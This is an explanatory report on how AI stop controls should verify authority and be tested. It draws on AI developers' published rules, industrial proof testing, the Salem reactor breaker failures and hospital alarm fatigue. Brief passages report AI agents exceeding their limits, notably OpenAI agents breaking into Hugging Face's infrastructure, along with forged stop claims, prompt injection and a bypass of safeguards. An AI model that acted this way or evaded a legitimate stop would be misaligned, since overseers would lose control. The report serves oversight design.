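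Another answer is to let any authorised person stop the system, but require the person who stopped it, or someone more senior, to approve a restart. This is the better default if an unnecessary halt does much less harm than an unwanted continuation. But it lets one mistaken or malicious employee keep a service down, so someone must be able to review the stop quickly. A restart may also need evidence as well as approval. After the US government's order in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that had prompted the order, then restored access to its withdrawn models in stages. Perez finds that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect restarting.

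In some disagreements, neither side is clearly the more cautious one. If one engineer wants to return to last month's model and another wants to retrain the current one, either choice might be safer. The system could pause until they agree, if pausing is safe, but the organisation still has to name someone to decide.

Comparing ranks can also lead an agent to ignore a stop it should obey. A developer might instruct an agent to finish every job it starts, and a user of that developer's product might then tell it to stop halfway through. The sensible reading is that the developer never meant to take away the user's power to cancel their own job. But OpenAI ranks developers above users, so a gate that compares only ranks would let the agent carry on.

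### What developers tell their models

Many stop requests reach a model as text, so its developer has to decide how the model should treat them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published documents on this, and all three want their models to accept legitimate human control.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version includes a principle on supporting human oversight and correction, which OpenAI placed at "root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new text with the August version, which already barred models from making it a goal to avoid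 shutdown but had no separate section on cooperating with shutdown.

Under the new principle, a model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut it down, and must obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise the concern through a proper channel where one exists. OpenAI reasons that a model can be confident and still wrong, so its judgement should not override the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it.

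Much depends on who counts as "authorised". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the section on oversight and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

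In that hierarchy, a message's authority comes from the channel that delivered it. In the 2025 version, the application, not the model, labels each message as coming from the system, the developer, the user or a tool. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. This is a good defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can't gain a developer's powers by writing "I am the developer" on a web page. But a genuine stop order also has no authority by default if it reaches the model through a web page, an email or a camera.

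*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. It says Claude should not undermine its legitimate principals' ability to adjust, correct, retrain or shut it down, but may express disagreement through legitimate channels. Where those principals differ about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say.

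Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should normally trust such a message no more than it would trust the user. But it can be less wary if the message asks it to be safer or more cautious. Askell and colleagues reason that Claude would agree to many such requests from an ordinary user anyway, so it doesn't matter much whether the claim is true. This fits the rule that a gate needs little evidence when obeying a forged message would do little harm.

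That reasoning applies better to a request to abandon one conversation than to a request to halt a hospital's scheduling system, which an ordinary user has no right to make. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists claims of authority among the specific questions to discuss, along with prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

Under the constitution, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive if its principals are no longer legitimate, for example because someone has stolen the model. It should still not resist being shut down, even by the thief. In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic has set the threshold for accepting a shutdown close to zero, even when Claude has strong evidence that the person ordering it has no authority.

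In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which it intends to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements make clear that an agent should not put off shutdown to finish its task. But a willingness to accept shutdown doesn't help an agent recognise who may order one, so an agent that doubts whether an order is genuine needs further guidance.

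All three documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Experiments on whether models comply with shutdown orders have mostly varied the model, the task and the wording of the order, not who gave it, so they provide little evidence of how well models can tell a legitimate order from a forged one.

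OpenAI has added a rule that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, which could make such experiments more informative. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wants models to behave consistently in training, testing and use so that it can measure their safety properly. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects. If models followed the broader version, a laboratory could be more confident that an agent that stopped in a drill would also stop in an emergency.

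### Orders from people without credentials

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

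A highway patrol officer plainly has the authority to order a car to stop. The officers holding back the traffic gave that order by positioning their vehicles, a signal human drivers understand without checking anyone's identity. But they had no account with Waymo and sent the car no password or signed message. A test that sent only properly signed stop commands would not have covered this case.

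The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them but not understood that they were giving an order. Better perception would fix the first fault but not the second, which concerns authority. Either way, the cost rule favours stopping. Someone could fake a police roadblock, perhaps to rob a passenger, but most apparent police roadblocks on freeways are real, and driving around a real one could take the car into a crash scene or towards people on foot.

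A self-driving car should require clearer evidence that someone is a police officer when that person waves it through a red light than when they raise a hand to stop it. Waving the car through overrides a safety rule, and an impostor who did so could cause a crash. The car should still be able to obey the gesture, because police do direct traffic through red lights.

Other people without credentials may have good reason to stop an AI system that they can't identify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face had as much reason as anyone to halt those agents, but it had no access to OpenAI's controls and didn't know to call OpenAI.

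A laboratory can't give every possible victim a credential to stop its AI system, because attackers would then have one too. It can instead let outsiders contact an employee who has the authority and the credential to stop the system, and give that employee evidence that it is causing harm. This works only if agents carry some mark that identifies their owner, and if the employee answers.

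## Proof tests for protections that are rarely used

Many chemical plants have a valve used only to cut off the flow when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If the pressure stays normal for five years, the valve stays open all that time, and operators in the control room can't tell whether it still works or has rusted open. The rust is a latent fault that stays hidden until someone tests the valve or needs it.

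The valve is part of a safety instrumented system, which also includes a pressure sensor and a logic unit that controls when the valve closes. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, cites these systems as an established form of the emergency shutdown that legislators now want for AI.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes between safe and dangerous failures of a safety system's parts in its guidance *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. A safe failure may cause a spurious trip, which people notice at once because it shuts the process down when nothing is wrong. A dangerous failure may prevent the system from acting in an emergency. It can stay hidden unless the system's own diagnostics detect it, and the chance that such a failure has occurred grows with time.

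Two international standards cover this problem: IEC 61508, which applies to electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which IEC (2016) developed from it for process industries such as chemicals. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes IEC 61511, which defines a proof test as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures so that a repair can return the system to "as new" condition or as near to it as is practical.

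### How often the protection will fail when needed

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protection won't work when an emergency calls for it. For a single channel (one sensor, one logic unit and one valve, with no backup), engineers estimate it from λ, the rate at which hidden faults arise, in faults per year, and T, the number of years between proof tests. We assume for now that each test finds every fault and that repairs take no time.

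- At time t after a test, the probability that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λt).
- When λt is below about 0.1, this is very close to λt.
- The probability therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value.

Average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

On average, a fault arises midway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. If a protection develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every fifty years, yearly tests leave a 1% chance that it will fail in an emergency. Monthly tests of the same equipment reduce that chance to about 0.08%, or one failure in 1,200 emergencies.

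The standards sort protections into four safety integrity levels, each ten times more reliable than the one below. A level 1 protection fails on between 1% and 10% of demands, and a level 2 protection on between 0.1% and 1%. In an example from Green and Bell, a system fails on 0.7% of demands with yearly tests and 1.4% with tests every two years, so skipping every other test drops it from level 2 to level 1.

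The formula applies only to protections that are rarely needed. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the limit as one demand a year and says tests should be much more frequent than demands. Otherwise, an emergency is likely to expose a fault before a test does.

### Faults that the test never reaches

Real tests miss things. Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal its coverage. If the coverage is c, those faults last until the next test, and the rest last until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment after L years:

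Average probability of failure on demand ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

The table keeps the rate at 0.02 faults a year and assumes a ten-year life.

| Coverage | Yearly tests | Monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1% | 0.08% |
| **90%** | 1.9% | 1.08% |
| **60%** | 4.6% | 4.05% |

At 60% coverage, testing monthly instead of yearly barely helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults that the test never reaches. A yearly test with 90% coverage leaves less than half the risk of a monthly test with 60%. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective* gives typical coverage as 40% to 90%, so 60% is not unusually low.

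Some gaps in testing are hard to avoid. HSE notes that testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder destroys it, and that other tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable material. Other gaps come from the way people test. Green and Bell mention testers who never check whether a valve closes fully, or who don't test under normal operating conditions. They also want testers to record how they found the equipment and how they left it. If a technician oils a valve before testing it, the test doesn't show whether the valve would have worked without the oil. Similarly, an engineer who renews an operator's credential on the morning of a stop test may fix the fault the test would have found.

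A partial test checks some of a protection's functions without operating all of it. HSE's example is a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year, in a plant that shuts down only once every four years. If the plant tests the valve only during those shutdowns, the probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. Between shutdowns, staff can move the valve part of the way without stopping the process. This reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, but not a valve that leaks when closed. The faults it can reveal account for 0.009 of the 0.016 a year. With a partial test every three months, the probability of failure on demand falls to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests would not bring it below 1.4%.

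The numbers are illustrative, but the same limit applies to a stop control. A laboratory could check every day that an operator can log in and send a stop command to a dummy agent. This check would quickly catch an expired password, but it would not show whether the real agents halt.

### When both channels fail together

Designers often add a second channel that can act alone if the first is broken. If faults occur independently in the two channels, the chance that both are broken at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. With 0.02 faults a year per channel and yearly tests, the average is about 0.013%, roughly 75 times lower than with one channel.

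A common-cause failure disables both channels at once. If one fault in twenty is of this kind, these shared faults add 0.05% to the risk, bringing the total to just over 0.06%. They then account for about four-fifths of the total, and adding a third identical channel would not prevent them.

### Two failures at Salem

In 1983, the Salem Unit 1 nuclear reactor in New Jersey had two circuit breakers in series on the power supply that held its control rods out of the core. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down, which engineers call a trip or scram. Each breaker had two opening mechanisms. The undervoltage trip released a latch when its coil lost power, and the shunt trip opened the breaker when its coil received power. The automatic protection system used only the undervoltage trip, while the operators' manual switch used both.

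On 25 February 1983, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and the shunt trips opened the breakers.

The automatic trip had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February. The operators saw the water level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds after the failure. The reactor stopped, and the plant's investigation concentrated on why the operators had acted. Staff found the failure only on 26 February, when questions from the NRC led them to re-examine the computer's printout of events. By then, they had restarted the reactor with two faulty breakers. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to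 then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

The two events did not damage the reactor. The NRC estimated a combined probability of about 0.5% that they would have led to core damage.

### What the tests and maintenance had missed

*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that Salem's owner tested one breaker each month using the undervoltage trip, so each breaker was tested every two months. The owner also operated the breakers more often using the shunt trip. Much of the use therefore exercised the mechanism that later worked, while adding to the wear on the breakers. NRC staff judged the programme ineffective.

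Breakers at Salem's second reactor had already failed twice, once in a test in August 1982 and once in a real trip on 6 January 1983, when one did not open. The company then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage trips on Unit 1, but it classed the job as unrelated to safety in its work orders, so there was no quality-assurance review. The work also did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on these breakers since they were installed.

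Both breakers opened correctly on 20 February and failed two days later. The formula assumes that a fault stays until a test reveals it, but a sticky latch can fail one day and work the next, so one successful test is weak evidence against an intermittent fault. NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage, Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) reports that in the tests the NRC ordered at other plants, a breaker at Arkansas Nuclear One passed and then failed a few days later. Another breaker there failed once and then passed ten tests in a row.

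Timing tests at the Maine Yankee plant showed that three of the eight breakers took 1.9, 2.7 and 10.3 seconds to open, when they should have taken less than a tenth of a second. A tester who recorded only whether they opened would have passed all three. The NRC suggested that slow opening might be an early sign that a breaker will later fail to open at all. That is a reason to record how long an AI system takes to halt, even when it meets its deadline.

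A different mistake had hidden the same sort of fault at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. Its routine test triggered both of a breaker's opening mechanisms together, so a breaker with a failed undervoltage trip still opened and passed. In November 1980, staff looking for an electrical fault happened to cut the power to four breakers, and none of them opened immediately. NRC's *Inadequate Periodic Test Procedure of PWR Protection System* (1981) recommended that plants test each mechanism separately, but required no written reply. An AI laboratory would make the same mistake if it tested its stop command and its power cut-off at the same time and recorded only that the system had stopped.

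Dircks attributes the Salem failures mainly to wear, which poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated. The exact mechanism remained uncertain, partly because someone had lubricated the failed devices soon after the event and investigators could not make them fail again.

### How often should Salem have tested?

A week after the second failure, NRC staff tried to answer this with the formulas above. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, started from a goal of no more than 3 breaker failures per 100,000 demands and calculated the test interval from it.

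| Assumption | Failure data | Interval needed |
|---|---|---|
| **The pair is a single system** | 1 failure of the pair in 250 reactor-years | 6 days |
| **The breakers fail independently** | 21 single failures in 220 reactor-years | 35 days |
| **The breakers fail independently** | Westinghouse's failure data | 2.5 years |

Westinghouse made the breakers. Houston warned that the models might be grossly oversimplified, and the spread of their results supports the warning. The 35-day figure leaves out common-cause failures, although one had apparently just disabled both breakers at once. The third row uses the same formula as the second with different data, and its interval is about 26 times as long.

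Testing every six days would also have caused problems. Salem's owner proposed testing the shunt trips every week, and Houston thought this might be counterproductive. Staff might forget to return the system to normal after a test. During the test, the breakers in service would take their signals from one set of logic circuits, so a single fault there could prevent an automatic trip. Dircks reports that NRC staff rejected the weekly tests because of the extra wear.

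Tests can cause spurious trips too. On 3 August 1979, staff at Turkey Point in Florida were testing one of three protection channels on a reactor at full power. The reactor would trip only if two channels signalled a trip. The channel under test was already giving one signal, and a voltage spike on a second channel produced the other. The reactor tripped and lost its outside power supply, according to NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979). The plant's other reactor also tripped. The term "safe failure" therefore needs some care, because an unnecessary shutdown can itself start an emergency.

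### The rules that followed

Before Salem restarted, its owner fitted new undervoltage trips, which the manufacturer had tested 25 times and the plant tested another ten times. The owner also agreed to test the undervoltage trips, the shunt trips and the manual switches separately before each startup, unless it had done so in the previous 24 hours. It would time the breakers every month. Every six months, it would lubricate them and measure the forces in the mechanism.

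In July 1983, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) extended the lessons to other plants. ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should shut down automatically and doesn't. Before restarting after any unplanned shutdown, plants had to establish its cause and how the safety equipment had responded. That rule addressed the failure of 22 February, when a real emergency tested the breakers and nobody read the result. An AI laboratory could lose the same kind of information if an operator's stop command failed, a colleague halted the agents by revoking their credentials, and the log recorded a successful stop.

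Plants also had to show that safety equipment worked after maintenance before returning it to service. Those with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* adds that plants had to test their different trip mechanisms independently.

At a meeting of an NRC advisory committee, W. Kerr asked how a second trip mechanism would fix a problem caused by poor maintenance and poor management. The question was fair, because a plant that neglects one mechanism may neglect both. But the shunt trips had worked on both days, so connecting them to the automatic signal would probably have opened the breakers without operator action. The two mechanisms shared little except the breaker, so a single cause was less likely to disable both of them than to disable two copies of the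 same latch.

### From breakers to software

Green and Bell apply the failure formula to random hardware faults. Software doesn't wear out. It usually stops working because someone changed it or something it depends on, and two servers running the same faulty update will fail in the same way. A separate part of IEC 61508 covers software and sets requirements for organisations that modify safety software (IEC, 2010). A third edition of the standard is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

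Changes also cause incidents in industrial control systems. When HSE sorted control-system incidents by primary cause, modifications accounted for 20% and mistakes in the specification for 44%, according to figures reproduced in a presentation for InstMC (2018), a British engineering institute. A proof test that only checks a system against its specification would miss those mistakes, as it would have missed the flaw in the Germanwings door.

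For an AI system's override channel, the relevant changes include new software, altered permissions, expired credentials and reorganised teams. Suppose a laboratory makes ten such changes a year, at random times, and each has a 1% chance of breaking the stop control. Assume also that a test finds any fault, that staff repair it at once, and that any test prompted by a change takes place within an hour of it.

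| When the laboratory tests | Tests a year | Average chance that the stop is broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly** | 12 | 0.4% |
| **After every change** | 10 | 0.001% |
| **After changes, but half go unnoticed** | 5 | 1% |
| **Monthly and after changes, but half go unnoticed** | 17 | 0.2% |

If the laboratory recognises every change that matters, testing after each one is far better than testing monthly, and takes fewer tests. Recognising them all is hard, because a supplier may update a login service without telling its customers, or an administrator may remove old permissions without knowing that the stop control needs one of them. Once half the changes go unnoticed, testing only after changes is worse than testing monthly. The laboratory should test both on a schedule and after changes, as Microsoft advises for emergency administrator accounts.

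People can skip a test after a change even when the rules require it. NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) describes a plant that returned three trip breakers to service after maintenance without separately testing their undervoltage trips. The report argues that public safety was unaffected because the shunt trips had been shown to work. Software can make such omissions less likely by not letting an update finish until someone has tested the stop control.

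Credentials that expire need slightly different treatment, because they stop working even if nobody changes anything. A stop test can succeed on Monday with a credential that expires on Tuesday. But the expiry date is known in advance, so the tester can record it and arrange a renewal and a new test before then.

The formula is still useful for comparing test plans, but a laboratory should be wary of quoting its output as the reliability of a stop control. In their example, Green and Bell estimate a failure rate from 750 similar devices that had run for ten years, and they recommend special statistical methods when there are fewer than ten failures. An AI laboratory may have only one override channel, which it has changed many times and seldom used.

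Staff changes can affect a stop control even when the software stays the same. Feldgoise and colleagues want anyone ordering an AI shutdown to know who controls the mechanism, how to contact them and how to verify that the intervention worked. If the only engineer who can revoke the agents' credentials moves to another team, the first two answers change, but a test of the software would still pass. A transfer or resignation should therefore prompt a new test of the stop control, just as a software update would.

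## Alarms and drills: whether a person responds

A laboratory that tests its stop command after every software change can still fail to stop an AI system if the engineer on call sleeps through the alarm. A person has to decide to use the override channel, and usually must first learn that something is wrong. Hospitals have some of the best evidence on how people respond to alarms, because patient monitors log each alarm and researchers have filmed what nurses do next.

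### From detection to confirmation

An alarm is one part of a chain, and each link can fail separately:

| Link | On a hospital ward | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | A monitor recognises a dangerous heart rhythm | Monitoring software recognises that the agent is deleting the wrong files |
| **Signal** | The monitor sounds a tone | The software pages the engineer on call |
| **Notice** | A nurse hears the tone | The engineer sees the page |
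| **Understand** | The nurse works out which patient is in danger | The engineer works out which agent to stop |
| **Act** | The nurse treats the patient | The engineer sends the stop command |
| **Confirm** | The nurse checks that the rhythm has recovered | The engineer checks that the agent has halted |

If each link works 95% of the time when the links before it have worked, the engineer sends the stop command in only 77% of emergencies (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Adding the confirmation as a sixth link lowers this to 74%.

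The links in a real chain are rarely equally reliable. If the engineer notices only half the pages and the other four links before confirmation each work 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 48% of the time. Making those four links perfect would raise that to only 50%, so the benefit depends heavily on which link a laboratory improves.

Delays also add up along the chain. If a system must halt within 30 seconds of the first sign of danger, and the engineer takes a minute to look at the page, the system will miss the deadline even if it halts one second after receiving the command. A test that starts timing at the command would leave out that minute.

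### An alarm every eight minutes

In 2010, a patient died at an American hospital after a monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue, which the IEC's medical alarm standard (2020) defines as a situation in which frequent alarm signals desensitise the person who should respond. Researchers have no agreed definition of the term, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025).

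Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which the researchers put at 187 per bed per day. That is about one every eight minutes, or one every four minutes for a nurse with two patients.

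Four nurse researchers then reviewed 12,671 alarms that had been triggered by six kinds of apparent abnormal heart rhythm, using the recorded heart traces, blood pressure and other signals. They judged 88.8% of these alarms false. Even the true alarms seldom required treatment. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

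The hospital had caused part of the problem by setting its monitors to beep for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Patients who had the condition all the time set off repeated alarms for something the nurses already knew about.

Ignoring the monitor was also dangerous. If interference from a loose electrode or a patient's movement continued long enough, the monitor stopped checking for abnormal rhythms and sounded an alarm to signal this. A nurse who dismissed that alarm as more noise would leave the patient without rhythm monitoring.

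The 88.8% figure applies only to the six types of rhythm alarm that Drew and colleagues checked. They checked only alarms that had occurred, so their figures don't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. A hospital that raises its alarm thresholds to cut false alarms needs to know both the false alarm rate and the miss rate, as does the owner of a gate.

### What nurses do when an alarm sounds

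In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied whether needless alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in patients' rooms. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door.

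Few of the alarms about patients' conditions needed any action: 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward. The researchers counted how many alarms needing no action the same patient had produced in the previous two hours, and used a statistical model to estimate the response time at each level:

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
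| **0 to 29** | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| **30 to 79** | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| **80 or more** | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In both places, the estimated response time was at least twice as long after 80 needless alarms as after fewer than 30. In the raw ward figures, nurses' median response time after 80 or more needless alarms was 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. But a quarter of the alarms went more than 57 minutes without a response, compared with about 18 minutes in the quietest group. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed these long delays. The raw figures come from only 58 alarms, so they are imprecise.

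The study doesn't prove that the needless alarms caused the delays. Patients who set off many alarms may be sicker or more restless, and their nurses may be busier. The sample was too small to adjust for workload. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of it.

A nurse who responds slowly to an alarm may still be listening. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) reports that in a larger 2017 study by Bonafide's team, nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond, and fewer than 1% of alarms needed action. But HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that they responded in about a minute to the 50 alarms that the researchers classed as critical. The nurses were evidently telling urgent alarms from trivial ones,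 at least most of the time.

They could do this only because they had some information to base it on. In the 2015 study, the text message sent to a nurse's phone gave the room number and the word "monitor", but nothing about the patient or the type of alarm. An engineer who receives a page reading "agent alert" has just as little information. A more informative message would strengthen the "understand" link without changing the number of alarms.

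### Whether fewer alarms help patients

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, describes an American programme that adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% and cut needless alarms by 43%, apparently without making patients less safe. But *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, a 2016 pilot study, found that new default settings and routine training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

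Another option is to wait before sounding the alarm. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit ended within 30 seconds. A 30-second delay would have silenced almost all of those roughly 490,000 alarms, but it would also have delayed the rest by 30 seconds. That may be worthwhile for a newborn whose oxygen reading keeps dipping and recovering. But if an AI system must halt within 30 seconds of the first sign of danger, the delay would leave no time to respond.

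Better training seems to improve how nurses handle alarms, though their performance beforehand is often poor. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. The other responses included silencing an alarm without looking for its cause. A controlled study from September 2026, *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, found that nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than those without it, and their response times improved.

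Showing that patients benefit is much harder. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* (2025), a small before-and-after study of anaesthesia staff, reports fewer adverse outcomes linked to alarm handling, but its outcome categories, such as threshold settings and alarm awareness, mostly concern how staff used the equipment. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, reviewed 13 publications and found no consistent evidence that quieter units had measurably improved patient safety. Programmes that combined several measures had not proved better than simpler ones, and in one German programme the noise reduction had partly worn off by the later follow-up.

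The strongest recent evidence comes from a randomised trial of alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of bed. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) asked 18 Australian wards either to cut back on these alarms or to stop using them. Before the trial, a committee of hospital managers and clinicians voted to accept the change if it added no more than 2 falls per 1,000 days of bed use.

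Reducing alarm use only just met that standard. The upper limit of the estimated increase was 2.00 falls, just under the margin before rounding. For wards told to stop using alarms altogether, the upper limit was 3.68 falls, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. It found no significant difference in falls between any of the conditions. Patients slept better on wards that were meant to have no alarms.

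The wards did not follow their instructions closely, which makes the result harder to interpret. Those told to eliminate the alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Still, if the alarms prevented many falls, the trial would probably have shown some sign of it. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests why they might not. In that research, 52% of these alarms were false, and a nurse who wasn't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. An unsteady patient can fall in much less time than that, so help can come too late even if the sensor works perfectly and a nurse responds to every alarm.

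### What hospitals have to test

The international standard for medical alarms mainly concerns the equipment. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2006), with its later amendments, covers the sounds and lights an alarm produces, the delays manufacturers must disclose, how staff can silence an alarm, and the records the system keeps. According to BSI's *Medical electrical equipment*, the standard does not specify which devices need alarms or what should set them off.

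The 2020 amendment distinguishes alarm systems that confirm delivery from those that don't guarantee it, a distinction that is useful well outside hospitals. A "distributed alarm system" sends an alarm through several devices, such as a monitor, a server and a phone, and must confirm delivery at each step or raise a technical alarm. Some of these systems can also receive a response from the person. The other kind only passes on information about alarms, and IEC does not intend anyone to rely on it to control a risk.

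If an alarm reaches a phone, the signal link worked, but the phone's owner may still be asleep. Even a button marked "acknowledge" proves only that someone pressed it, possibly to stop the noise.

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026, require the American hospitals it accredits to identify their most important alarms and write policies for managing them. The policies must cover how staff respond, who may change or switch off an alarm, and how the hospital checks each alarm for "accurate settings, proper operation, and detectability". At least detectability depends on more than the machine, because a working alarm may be inaudible behind a closed door.

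The alarm rule sets no response time and doesn't require a drill, so a hospital can meet it without ever timing a nurse's response to a monitor alarm. But the same document requires hospitals to define an acceptable time for reporting dangerous laboratory results and to evaluate whether staff meet it.

The Joint Commission requires resuscitation training when staff join, periodically afterwards, and when their responsibilities change. It gives examples of possible formats, such as a skills day or a "mock code", which is a simulated cardiac arrest. A committee must also review real cases, and might examine, for example, how quickly staff responded. These reviews are valuable, but they can reveal a fault only after a patient has been exposed to it.

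Equipment maintenance gets closer attention, but hospitals still fall short. *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* (Bernstein, 2026) lists incomplete maintenance of high-risk equipment as the fourth most common medical equipment problem that surveyors recorded in 2025.

### Emergencies staged on real wards

Some hospitals test the whole emergency response by staging an emergency where a real one might happen, which educators call in situ simulation. An instructor puts a mannequin in a bed, tells a nurse that the patient has stopped breathing, and starts a stopwatch. The staff have to use their own phones, trolleys and corridors.

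The method finds faults that checking each piece of equipment separately can miss. A defibrillator may pass its daily check even though the number on the wall for summoning help is out of date, or the defibrillator is in a locked room and someone on the day shift has taken the key home. In 2004, the National Patient Safety Agency found that hospitals in Britain were using 27 different numbers to call a cardiac arrest team, so a nurse who changed jobs could easily have dialled the wrong one.

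*Simulation of In-Hospital Pediatric Medical Emergencies and Cardiopulmonary Arrests* (Hunt and colleagues, 2008) reports response times from 34 unannounced mock emergencies involving children. The first member of the emergency team typically arrived after six minutes. In the simulated cardiac arrests, staff typically took a minute and a half to begin chest compressions and more than four minutes to ask for a defibrillator. Recording only that the team came would not have shown which steps were slow.

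*In Situ Simulation* (Patterson and colleagues, 2013) describes 90 simulations in a children's emergency department that identified 73 latent faults, nearly one per simulation. The Joint Commission's newsletter (2026) summarizes a more recent study of failures in emergency response across American veterans' hospitals. The researchers found frequent problems in the initial evaluation, in calling the team and in the response itself, often because of equipment faults or poor communication.

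A list of hazards found in simulations is weaker evidence of their benefit than a fall in deaths. Andreatta and colleagues (2011) reported that survival after cardiac arrest at a children's hospital rose to about 50% as the hospital ran more mock codes. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes over those years could explain the rise. The main reason to run ward simulations is that they find faults, which is a reasonable justification as long as someone fixes them.

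### Rare targets and planted threats

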